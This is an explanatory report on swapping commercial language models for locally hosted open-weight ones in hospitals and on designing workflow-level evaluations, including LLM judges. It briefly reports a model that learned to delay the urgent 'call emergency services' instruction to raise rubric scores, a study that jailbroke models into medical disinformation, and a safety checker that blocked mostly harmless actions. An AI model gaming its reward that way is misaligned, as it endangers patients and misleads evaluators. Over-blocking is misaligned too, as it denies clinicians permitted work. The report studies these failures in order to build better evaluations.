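| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | about 4 | 60 GB |
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 32 | 96 GB |
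| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 8 | 235 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16 | 810 GB |

The text the model is processing also takes up memory. Lausanne's server had three older graphics processors with 72 GB of memory in total, so Xu and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The processors did not support a 16-bit format that many developers use, so the team had to store models in that format at 32 bits. This doubled the models' size and pushed parts of them into the server's slower main memory.

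Engineers often store each parameter with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Warner and colleagues compared several versions of Qwen3 30B. Storing it at 8 bits hardly changed its scores, but a 4-bit version did slightly worse on most tests. A hospital that chooses a model for its published score and then installs a 4-bit copy should therefore test that copy.

The hardware and the model also limit context length, the amount of text that the model can handle at once. Saint-Luc's software adds at most 20 of a patient's documents to the prompt and stops at 50,000 characters. At Lausanne, one medical model could accept 8,000 tokens but stopped generating text after about 1,000, which cut off its translations of long letters.

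Speed matters too, as it did when Penda chose GPT-4o. Saint-Luc lets users switch off the model's reasoning to get a faster answer. One complaint during its pilot was that no response had arrived after three minutes.

### Network access, safety filters and maintenance

Saint-Luc's model has no internet connection, so its developers copied selected parts of PubMed onto the hospital's network and built a local search for them. They could not do the same with UpToDate, which physicians often consult, because it does not allow automatic processing. At a hospital in Shanghai, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, left out UpToDate and another drug reference because both require a license and an outside connection, and used the drugs' package inserts instead. Moving a tool on site can therefore cut it off from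 its best sources, and someone has to keep the local copies current.

Running the model locally has technical advantages. For example, when other programs have to read the model's output, Saint-Luc's software forces it into a fixed format, which can prevent some of the format errors that often follow a change of model.

A hospital that downloads a model's weights also has to supply its own safety filters, whereas OpenAI runs classifiers around GPT-5.6 as part of its service. Models also differ in what they refuse. Yang and colleagues asked seven models to write medical disinformation and, if a model refused, tried again with standard tricks. DeepSeek-R1 kept refusing in 2% of cases. The highest rate was 30%, for a reasoning version of GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot. Clinicians rarely ask for disinformation, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a new model will refuse the same requests as the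 old one. The study used DeepSeek's own online service, so a local copy might behave differently.

The hospital also becomes responsible for maintaining the model. Before Saint-Luc updates its model, staff test the new version on MedQA and on the hospital's own tasks. Selected physicians then use it in practice and decide whether everyone else should get it. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian regulator that the assistant was an in-house medical device, a status that requires the hospital to meet standards for safety, performance and quality management. Monitoring proved harder because users rated fewer than 1% of responses after the hospital-wide launch, so their feedback might not reveal a decline in quality.

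### A replacement that also removed a search

In *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested software that has a base model play several medical specialists and consults only the few that a case seems to need. They ran it on four commercial models and two small medical ones, MedGemma-4B and Hulu-Med-4B. The medical models ran locally without network access, so the simulated specialists lost the part of their memory that depended on outside searches.

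MedGemma-4B scored 0.9941 for how closely the facts in its conclusions matched the reference answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best commercial model, scored 0.9940. But the experiment changed both the model and the configuration. If A is Gemini, B is MedGemma, c is the full configuration and c′ is the one without outside searches, the difference has two parts:

S(B,c′) − S(A,c) = [S(B,c) − S(A,c)] + [S(B,c′) − S(B,c)]

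The first bracket is the effect of replacing the model, and the second is the effect of removing the searches from MedGemma's version. The experiment measured only their sum. The searches might have raised MedGemma's score, or lowered it by returning irrelevant results.

Gemini still scored 0.9936 with every kind of memory switched off, which suggests that the searches mattered little for that model. They may still have mattered for MedGemma, because the effect of retrieval can vary greatly between models. Running Gemini with only the outside searches switched off would have given S(A,c′) and allowed a fair comparison of the two models in the reduced tool.

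The measure also makes the tie hard to interpret. The reference answers scored only 0.9972 when the researchers graded them in the same way, so there was almost no room above 0.994. Xiang and colleagues report that their software diagnosed 183 of 200 real hospital cases correctly, but that test compared different software on the same base model, so it does not show whether the small models could replace Gemini.

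### Six small models on Lausanne's records

Xu and colleagues tested six open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 on seven tasks, mostly using French records from their own hospital.

| Task | Test material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find two planted sentences | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 0.998 |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 documents | F1 of 0.34 |
| Find immune-related side effects in cancer patients | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
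| Translate letters into English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three of the six models |
| Summarize letters for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | 0.169 out of 1 for word overlap |
| Rewrite letters for patients | 14 discharge letters | No easier to read than the originals |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatments | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfactory on any criterion |

In the first task, the researchers hid the sentences "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple" in different parts of a letter and asked what color the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small almost always answered correctly. This shows that both models can find and connect two facts in a long letter, but a purple dinosaur stands out in a medical record much more than a relevant laboratory result does.

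Removing identifying details from records starts with finding them, and five of the six models found essentially no patient names. One of these, Meditron3-8B, answered "John Doe" for every document, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid revealing personal information. The hospital had trained RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, on 3,010 of its own annotated documents, and it reached an F1 of 0.94. A hospital that wants to remove identifying details on site may therefore do better with a small specialized model than with a general one. Such models are also cheap to run. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, notes that they work on consumer-grade hardware.

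The translations were much better. Clinicians found invented content in none of Mistral Small's 20 letters and in one each from Llama and Falcon3. They found it in 11 of 20 from Meditron3-Phi4, a medical version of Microsoft's Phi-4, and in two from Phi-4 itself. Extra medical training seems to have damaged this model's other abilities. But such training doesn't always have this effect. In Warner and colleagues' tests, MedGemma 27B beat the general model it was based on.

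The evidence on summaries is weaker. The researchers scored summaries by word overlap with a reference text, so a good summary in different words would score poorly. The decision-support test had only ten cases, but three clinicians rated every answer and were not satisfied with any model's accuracy, safety or reasoning.

Xu and colleagues conclude that small open-weight models are suitable for simple retrieval but not yet for decision support, de-identification or summarizing. That seems right for these models as the team used them, without worked examples, retrieval or further training. The team did not test a commercial model on the same tasks, so the study can't show how much better one would have done. Larger models also make mistakes in some of this work. In a study that Xu and colleagues cite, about 40% of GPT-4's discharge summaries contained hallucinations or left out critical details.

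Liu and colleagues had better results with a model of similar size, Qwen3-14B stored at 4 bits. The model had the much narrower job of checking outpatient prescriptions, and the software looked up each drug by its code and put the package insert into the prompt. The model hallucinated on 10 of 213 prescriptions with this information, compared with 42 without it. On its own, the tool flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and wrongly flagged 15 of the 151 appropriate ones. None of the prescriptions contained a significant drug interaction, so the study does not show whether the tool would catch one.

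### Do open-weight models score as well on questions?

People who argue that open-weight models have caught up with proprietary ones may mean that the models score as well on test questions, work as well in the same tool, or lead to equally good patient outcomes when clinicians use them. Most of the evidence is about test scores.

In a Harvard study from March 2025, an open-weight model matched GPT-4 on difficult published cases. Gaige reports that Llama 3.1 405B gave the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases and GPT-4 in 64%, a difference of about four cases out of 70. Llama did just as well on 22 cases published after its training ended, so memorization probably doesn't explain its score. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 16 months before Llama 3.1, so the study showed only that open-weight models could catch up with an older commercial model. It didn't show that they had overtaken the best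 ones.

Newer comparisons can have the opposite bias. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, includes three commercial models released between March and June 2026, but none of its nine open-weight models is newer than May 2025. Any performance gap between the two groups could be due to the models' age.

Mwaniki and colleagues compared models from the same period, the summer of 2025. Kenyan nurses wrote clinical scenarios, and physicians rated the responses to 507 of them without knowing the source of each answer. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma performed about as well as GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five averaged more than 4 out of 5 on every measure, which left little room for differences to appear, and pairs of raters often disagreed. The researchers accessed both open-weight models through Hugging Face, a hosting company, rather than running them on a clinic's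 own hardware.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of GPT-4o on 47 real admission notes from Chinese hospitals, and each model diagnosed 64% correctly. Both also answered 97.7% of questions correctly when extracting facts from discharge summaries. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 28 times as many as the largest model in the Lausanne test, so Lausanne's poor results do not apply to open-weight models in general.

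In tests from 2026, the best commercial models usually lead, but the margin varies:

- Warner and colleagues found a small gap on questions with checkable answers, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a win rate of 66% and GLM 4.7 had 62%. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.2 led the best open-weight model by 64% to 57%.
- In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), a multilingual test, the best of 44 open-weight models answered 74.7% of questions correctly, and several commercial models exceeded 75%.
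- In *LiveMedBench* (2026), commercial models were generally ahead, but the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 25.0% and Gemini 3 Pro only 18.3%.

A hospital may not have the hardware to run the most competitive open-weight models. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on health records, found that very large open-weight models were highly competitive, but the team used them through online services because it lacked the hardware to run them locally.

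### Do they work as well in the same tool?

The same competition entry provides a rare test of how prompts affect this comparison. For one of the tasks, the researchers ran the same ten prompts on several models:

| | GPT-5.2 | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten prompts | 85.0 | 76.2 | 8.8 |
| Each model's best prompt | 94.7 | 92.5 | 2.2 |

Depending on the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored from 1.9 points lower than gpt-oss-120b to 23.9 points higher. A hospital that replaced GPT-5.2 with gpt-oss-120b and kept its old prompt could see almost no change in score or a very large drop. Choosing a new prompt for the open-weight model might recover most of the loss.

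Tests of more complex software also gave mixed results. The open-weight Qwen model matched GPT-5.2 when each ran on its own, but did slightly worse in ClinicalAgents. Llama 3.3 did much worse in MAI-DxO than on its own. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran simulated consultations using the same software for every model. The open-weight Kimi-K2.6 passed 23.4%, close to the 24.3% for GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, while the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-pro passed 8.1%.

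A hospital can also adapt the tool to the new model. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* describes several studies in which small open-weight models approached or beat larger commercial ones after researchers trained them further, improved retrieval or split the task into steps. These results are encouraging for hospitals with the staff to do this work, but they do not show that an open-weight model can replace a commercial one without it.

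### Do patients fare as well?

There seems to be no published study in which clinicians treated patients with the same tool running on a commercial model in one group and an open-weight model in the other. The experiment by Bean and colleagues included both kinds of model, but not clinicians or real patients.

The study by Liu and colleagues comes closer to clinical work. Two junior pharmacists reviewed the 213 prescriptions, and each prescription was checked once with the local tool and once without it. The pharmacists caught 34 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions without the tool and 61 with it. Their overall accuracy rose from 82.6% to 97.2%. This was higher than the tool's own 93.0% because the pharmacists dismissed many of its false alarms. The average review time fell from 2.3 minutes to 1.1, excluding the model's running time, because the software had prepared its output in advance.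 But these were past prescriptions, so no patient's treatment changed, and the study did not compare the tool with a commercial model.

*Performance and Effectiveness of DeepSeek in Assisting Diagnosis* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek as an aid to intern physicians on the records of 200 critically ill patients. It was also a retrospective study at a single hospital. Saint-Luc's assistant had 1,028 real users in its first five months, and more than half used it at least weekly. These figures show that clinicians will use a local model, but Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time savings or patient outcomes, so we can't tell from them whether it improves clinicians' work.

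The trial by Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes, but it compared a commercial model's help with no help. Two versions of a tool would probably differ less than a tool and no tool, so a trial comparing their effects on patients might need even more than the 9,691 patients in that trial. Differences in clinicians' decisions should be easier to detect. Penda's AI Consult would suit a trial of two versions because its designers made the base model easy to replace.

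## Designing a workflow-level evaluation

A hospital that wants to replace a commercial model with an open-weight one has to test both models inside its own tool, with its own staff. Drafting discharge summaries is a good example because several hospitals have already tested tools for it. A patient's other doctors use the discharge summary to learn what happened in the hospital and what they need to do next. April Liang, a hospital physician interviewed for Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), needs 15 to 30 minutes to write one.

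Suppose that a hospital wants a tool to draft these summaries and must choose between commercial model A and open-weight model B.

### Intended use and comparison group

The evaluation team starts by writing down the intended use, for example: "Each morning, the tool drafts a summary for every adult on the general medical wards who is about to go home. The patient's physician edits the draft and signs it." This statement excludes children and surgical patients, and it requires the team to judge the signed summary as well as the draft. A tool that sent text directly to patients would need different evidence, as *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) points out.

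The team also needs to know how staff do the work in practice. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends interviewing staff and collecting examples of what they ask a tool during a pilot. Few studies examine practice this closely. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, which interviewed Raji, cites a review that found only 5% of studies of medical LLMs used real patient data.

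The comparison group should be physicians who write summaries the way they do now. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six with omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. Without the physicians' notes, the omissions would have looked like a defect of the tool. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) instead used a "Do Nothing" control, which had more potential for harm than any of the LLMs tested. Inaction can hurt patients, but it is too weak a comparison for a ward where physicians already write the summaries.

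A trial at Kyoto University Hospital had three groups. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, asked 17 physicians to write discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented eye patients. Eight physicians edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts. Experts who did not know the source rated overall quality out of 10:

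| | Edited drafts | Written from scratch | Unedited drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letters | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The tool seems to raise quality when its drafts are edited, although only the result for referral letters was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between physicians. Testing the drafts alone would have suggested that the tool lowers quality.

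### Errors, omissions, time and harm

The main outcome should be the share of signed summaries that contain at least one clinically important error or omission, because those are the mistakes that reach the next doctor. In the emergency department study, one draft listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed these items, but the least experienced one left them in.

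Finding omissions requires raters who have read the patient's full record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, with one in each pair written by a physician and the other by GPT-4o inside the hospital's Epic record system. The raters reported no hallucinations, but they saw only the summaries, so they could not have recognized a plausible invention or a fact missing from both.

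The team should count serious errors separately, because an average score can hide them. In the Dutch study, the physicians' and the AI's summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15, but both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI's. Twenty AI summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, and half of those lacked the course of the illness. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study of 100 hospital stays, reviewers liked the two kinds equally well, although the AI's were more likely to contain errors. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a pilot of 356 AI-drafted visit notes in which 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected.

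The amount of editing is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians changed 31.5% of the text in AI summaries and 44.8% of the text in summaries by other physicians. They were told to edit every summary to the same standard, so less editing probably meant a better draft. On a busy ward, little editing could also mean that the physician hardly read the draft.

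The evaluation team should measure time using the record system's logs. In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, 11 physicians received drafts by email every morning and thought they saved more than 10 minutes per summary. The logs showed that they saved three minutes at most. The researchers suggest that correcting a draft feels like less effort than writing one. The physicians also reported less burnout, which is worthwhile in itself, but the team shouldn't treat it as evidence of time saved.

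Harm to patients, such as a medication error after discharge, matters most, but it is usually too rare for one hospital to compare between groups. The team can still investigate every suspected case, preferably with two independent reviewers. At Stanford, one physician thought a draft was likely to cause moderate harm because it did not explain that a course of antibiotics was complete and that the remaining tablets were preventive, but independent reviewers saw no risk in the draft.

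### Scoring whole tasks

A summary can name the right diagnosis and still leave out the blood test that the patient needs next week. The benchmark KlinikeBench measures how often models get one part of a task right without completing the rest. Fang and colleagues had clinicians write 333 cases, each with a patient for a language model to play. The model under test has up to 32 turns to question the patient, order tests and record a diagnosis. It passes only if it meets four criteria:

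- The diagnosis is correct.
- The model took every required action, such as ordering a particular test.
- The details of those actions met the case's rules.
- The model asked about every topic on the clinicians' must-ask list.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate of the 31 models, but it passed only 29.4% of the cases. It diagnosed 90.7% of them correctly and covered 89.9% of the must-ask topics on average, but took all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases.

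The models' ranking also depends on the measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on diagnosis (89.2% to 80.2%), but GPT-5.4 passed more whole tasks (23.4% to 16.8%). Having to ask for information also widened GPT-5.4's lead over the open-weight DeepSeek-v4-pro. GPT-5.4 diagnosed about 3 percentage points more cases when the researchers supplied the patient's intake information all at once, and about 51 points more when the models had to ask for it in conversation.

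A supervising doctor might think better of the models than their pass rates suggest. A typical case has four must-ask topics and five required actions, so a model that handled each of the nine correctly 90% of the time would get all nine right in only 39% of cases. Some omissions are also harmless, and no doctors took the test. A team evaluating discharge summaries could instead decide in advance which omissions count as failures, such as leaving out a new medicine or a pending test result, and report the others separately.

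### Physicians, patients and departments

The Kyoto trial also shows why the team must choose the right unit of analysis. Physicians with the tool finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster on average. If the 102 summaries are treated as independent, this difference is just statistically significant (P = 0.047). But only 17 physicians wrote them, six each, and a physician who writes one summary quickly tends to write the others quickly too. When the researchers accounted for this, the difference was no longer significant (P = 0.18). The two confidence intervals suggest that the 102 summaries held about as much information as 50 independent ones.

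In a live trial, the hospital could randomly assign either patients or physicians. Assigning patients gives a larger sample, but the same physician would then write some summaries with the tool and some without, and might copy the tool's format into the ones written without it. Assigning physicians avoids this but requires more physicians.

The team should also name a few subgroups in advance, such as patients with very long stays or summaries signed by junior physicians. Mehri and colleagues reported results by department, but had only 12 summaries from obstetrics and gynecology and three from dentistry. Even if none of a department's 12 summaries contained a serious error, its true error rate could be as high as 22%.

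### A factorial design with eight arms

A factorial design tests every combination of several choices. The hospital has three to make:

- **Model:** A or B.
- **Retrieval:** Off, so that the model gets only the notes from the current stay, or on, so that the software also searches the patient's older records.
- **Review:** Off, so that researchers score the draft as it is, or on, so that a physician edits it first.

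This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, or arms. The table shows invented results for the percentage of summaries with no important error or omission.

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, no retrieval | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Draft, retrieval | 82 | 82 | 0 |
| Edited, no retrieval | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| Edited, retrieval | 91 | 92 | −1 |

Model A leads Model B by 6 points when the models are tested alone, but B leads by 1 point in the complete tool. Retrieval adds 2 points to A's drafts and 8 to B's, so the interaction between model and retrieval is −6 points. In the edited summaries, retrieval adds 1 point for A and 4 for B, so the interaction shrinks to −3 points, because physicians correct some of the errors that retrieval would have prevented.

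A team that added one part at a time could not work this out. If it added retrieval first and review second, retrieval would seem to account for 6 points of the 7-point drop in A's lead. If it added review first, retrieval would seem to account for only 3 points and review for 4.

The four arms without review need no physicians to edit the drafts, so the hospital can run the same 2,000 past patients through all of them. In the other four arms, at 10 minutes per summary, physicians would need a total of about 1,333 hours to edit 2,000 cases per arm, but only 133 hours to edit 200 per arm. Each physician should edit only one draft per patient, because what they learn from the first draft would help them correct a second.

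The results with physicians are less precise because they come from fewer summaries. An estimate of an interaction combines the chance errors of four arms. With 200 edited summaries per arm, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points for a comparison of two arms and 8 points for an interaction, too wide to detect the 3-point interaction in the example. With 2,000 drafts per arm, the margin for an interaction would be 3.5 points or less. The team could therefore use the drafts to find the large interactions and drop the worst combinations, then test only the two or three that remain with physicians. To learn whether the tool is better than current practice, the team also needs a ninth group, physicians who write without it.

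*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind in simulated radiology documentation. Six models worked with and without fixed safety rules, and with and without an LLM that checked each action in advance. The rules and the checker each reduced the rate of serious errors by about 3 percentage points, and the two together reduced it by about 6, so there was little sign of an interaction between them. The choice of model affected the error rate more than either safeguard did. Two-thirds of the actions the checker blocked were fine.

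### How many cases a non-inferiority test needs

The hospital may want model B because it keeps records on site, even if its summaries are no better than A's. The hospital then needs a non-inferiority test, which checks whether B is worse than A by more than a margin fixed in advance. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

If both models summarize the same patients, the number of patients needed is roughly:

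n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ²

Here, d is the share of patients for whom exactly one of the two summaries is acceptable, and δ is the margin. The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing the test if the models are equally good.

The formula comes from scoring each patient +1 if only B's summary is acceptable, −1 if only A's is, and 0 otherwise. If the models are equally good, the scores average zero and have a variance of d, so their mean over n patients has a standard error of √(d/n). The margin δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of these standard errors. Solving δ = 2.8 × √(d/n) for n gives the formula.

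| Patients with only one acceptable summary (d) | Margin (δ) | Patients needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 points | about 870 |
| 10% | 1 point | 7,840 |
| 20% | 3 points | about 1,740 |
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 3,140 |

Dividing the margin by three multiplies the number of patients by nine. The last row might apply to a rare but dangerous error, such as a missing drug allergy. The test is also harder to pass if B really is slightly worse. If B is truly 1 point worse and the margin is 3 points, B is only 2 points inside the margin, and the test needs about 1,960 patients instead of the 870 in the first row.

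Clinicians should choose the margin based on how much harm they would accept. In a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, a 3-percentage-point margin allows up to 600 extra faulty summaries a year. That may be tolerable for drafts that physicians will correct, but not for signed summaries.

The formula assumes that the results are independent, which is reasonable for drafts of different patients' summaries. For edited summaries, the team has to account for correlation between results from the same physician, as in Kyoto. If each physician edits 20 summaries and this correlation is 0.05, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from 870 to about 1,700.

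### What LLM judges can and cannot replace

The four arms without review would produce 8,000 drafts, too many for physicians to read. An LLM judge could read them all, but how far to trust it depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges and compared agreement rates in 13 of them. In those 13, judges agreed with experts in 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. Judges generally did better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria than on open-ended ones like counseling. Agreement also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

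A judge can also agree with clinicians about most notes and still miss the few unsafe ones, much as GPT-5 mini did with missed diagnoses. The team therefore needs to measure what share of the unsafe notes the judge catches. Omissions are again the hardest errors to find. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of eight judge designs. The judges detected added or altered content well, but they could hardly tell a note with a fact removed from the complete version. They did better when they checked each fact from the visit separately.

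*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) applies the same idea to discharge summaries. A panel of LLMs checks each summary against clinicians' list of key facts. The developers consider the panel a reliable stand-in for expert review. The panel spares clinicians most of the reading, but they still have to decide which facts matter.

A judge's prompt can greatly change the results. In an audit of three commercial tools that write visit notes, rewording the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The team should therefore settle the judge's model version, prompt and scoring criteria before the test. Using several judges only partly solves the problem. In a study of a pediatric tool, the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and when asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians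 considered unsafe.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes using judges to supplement expert ratings, not to replace them. Suppose the judge finds an important omission in 12% of the 8,000 drafts. Experts then read a random sample of 400 and find such omissions in 18%, while the judge found them in 11% of the same sample. The judge's figure is 7 points too low in the sample, so a simple corrected estimate for all the drafts is 12 + 7 = 19%. The better the judge's ratings predict the experts', the fewer expert ratings the team needs.

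### When evaluation becomes intervention

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that a judge becomes part of the tool once a team uses its scores to choose a prompt or train a model. In their example, a tool writes a visit note that leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The note passes if the judge's criteria do not cover follow-up advice. If the team then tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, it may raise the score while choosing a prompt that omits such advice even more often.

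Abou Mrad and colleagues cite some evidence that this happens. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. In another study, researchers trained a model on the sum of its scores on separate criteria. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points with extra advice. Neither result involved harm to real patients, and Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that several of their claims rest mainly on preprints.

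Even a perfect judge would not completely solve the problem, because the highest of many scores is usually high partly by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 prompts, each on a different set of 200 drafts, and every prompt's true rate of acceptable summaries is 80%. The best score would still be about 85% on average.

The team should test the chosen version against the one it would replace, on cases that nobody used during development. Assessors should not know which version wrote a summary or what score the judge gave it, and the team should set the acceptance criteria in advance. Once the team revises the tool because of results on these cases, the cases are no longer an independent test. This level of testing seems right for any change that could harm patients, though it would be excessive for a layout correction. Abou Mrad and colleagues also recommend more evidence for changes that are riskier,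 affect more patients or are harder to reverse.

### From a model ranking to a controlled trial

Model rankings are useful at the start of this process because no hospital can run an eight-arm experiment on 31 models. As Ye and colleagues point out, benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and they can reveal some failures early. GPT-4o passed 3.9% of KlinikeBench's tasks and Claude Opus 5 passed 29.4%, so a hospital could reasonably leave GPT-4o out. But it should keep several models on the shortlist, since differences of a few points can disappear once the models are built into a tool. It should also choose a ranking that tests a task close to its own, such as summarizing records in its own language.

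The shortlisted models then go through four stages:

| Stage | What happens to the drafts | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Researchers score drafts for past patients | Which models and settings to keep |
| Silent running | The tool drafts summaries for current patients, but their physicians do not see them | How it handles unfinished records, delays and breakdowns |
| Supervised pilot | A few physicians edit and sign the drafts | Errors left after review, editing time and how often physicians use the drafts |
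| Controlled trial | Some physicians get drafts and others do not | Whether the tool improves on current practice |

The Dutch study was close to silent running, because the hospital switched the tool on only for the research and no physician could edit its drafts. The tool failed to produce a summary for six of the 300 patients with a finished letter, and the researchers left those patients out. That is reasonable in a study of writing quality, but a workflow evaluation should count these cases as failures, since a physician waiting for a draft would have received nothing.

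In Stanford's supervised pilot, physicians used AI text in 57% of the final notes for 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). This shows they found the drafts useful fairly often. But the pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tool or something else reduced their burnout.

Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that NYU Langone has compared AI drafts with physicians' summaries and now plans to give the tool to some clinicians and not others. For the hospital in the example, a trial could have three groups: physicians without the tool, physicians with model A and physicians with model B.

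Before each stage, the team should decide what result would stop the project. For example, it might end the pilot if more than 2% of signed summaries contain a serious error.

Several reporting guidelines list what a published study should include. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in general, DECIDE-AI covers the early clinical evaluation of AI decision support, and CONSORT covers randomized trials. CONSORT-AI, an extension of CONSORT, adds the exact version of the AI, how staff handled its inputs and outputs, and an analysis of its errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a similar list for LLM judges.

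Following a guideline makes a study easier to assess but doesn't guarantee a good design. Takayama and colleagues followed CONSORT, but they registered their trial six months after it ended, and only one expert rated each case.

### Are such studies worth the trouble?

Trials can be short. A randomized trial at UCLA Health tested two AI tools that write visit notes, with 238 doctors and about 72,000 visits in two months, HealthDay reports. The Kyoto trial took less than four weeks. Its results appeared 19 months later, but a hospital can act on its own results without waiting for a journal.

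The cost depends mostly on the margin. Suppose physicians spend 10 minutes rating each draft and their time costs $150 an hour. Rating two drafts for each of 870 patients would take 290 hours and cost $43,500, about a ninth of what Saint-Luc paid for its server. With a 1-point margin and 7,840 patients, the cost would be $392,000. Few hospitals could justify that alone, but several could share the cost, and an LLM judge could reduce the number of drafts physicians have to rate.

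The results also come from one hospital, and UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time and improve* acknowledges that findings from a single medical center may not apply elsewhere. Local results are an advantage for the hospital that runs the study, because it needs to know how the tool works with its own records and staff. A smaller hospital could rely on published trials for the effect on care and repeat only the offline test and silent running on its own patients.

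The hardest objection to answer is that results are soon outdated. The Kyoto trial used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and Stanford's pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Stanford switched its tool off in April 2026 to make way for a similar one from its record-system vendor. The pilot's error rates are weak evidence of how the vendor's tool will perform, and no hospital can run a new trial for every model release.

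But the hospital can reuse much of the work when its model changes, including its lists of key facts, time logs, acceptance criteria and measurements of how often physicians make mistakes without the tool. With these materials, it can repeat the offline test and reserve longer studies for changes that could affect how physicians work. Stanford's researchers are now planning a system for evaluating vendors' tools.

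## Re-testing a tool after its model or software changes

A tool can change after a hospital has tested and bought it, without the hospital deciding to change it. The developer of the base model may release a new version or withdraw the old one, which forces every tool built on the old one to switch models. The vendor may also switch to another developer's model, edit the prompt or add new guidelines to the knowledge base. OpenEvidence, for example, switched to a new default model in September 2026.

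A fixed version label makes such changes easier to notice but may not guarantee fixed behavior. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes a non-medical experiment on how strongly GPT-4o influences AI agents that adapt to its evaluations. The measure of influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was zero in all eight runs in June, although the procedure and the dated version of GPT-4o were the same. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. This is a single case, but a hospital relying on the version label would not have been alerted to the change.

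Few published studies have measured medical performance before and after an update, and their results are mixed. In the emergency department study by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected fewer of the missed diagnoses than the older Claude Sonnet 4, though the difference could be due to chance. A much larger study found an improvement.

### Seven versions of Hyperscribe

Hyperscribe, made by the health-records company Canvas Medical, listens to a visit and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a prescription. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) ran seven versions of Hyperscribe on the same 823 cases. Of these, 736 came from real visits by 168 patients, and the team invented the other 87 to cover situations that were rare in the real cases.

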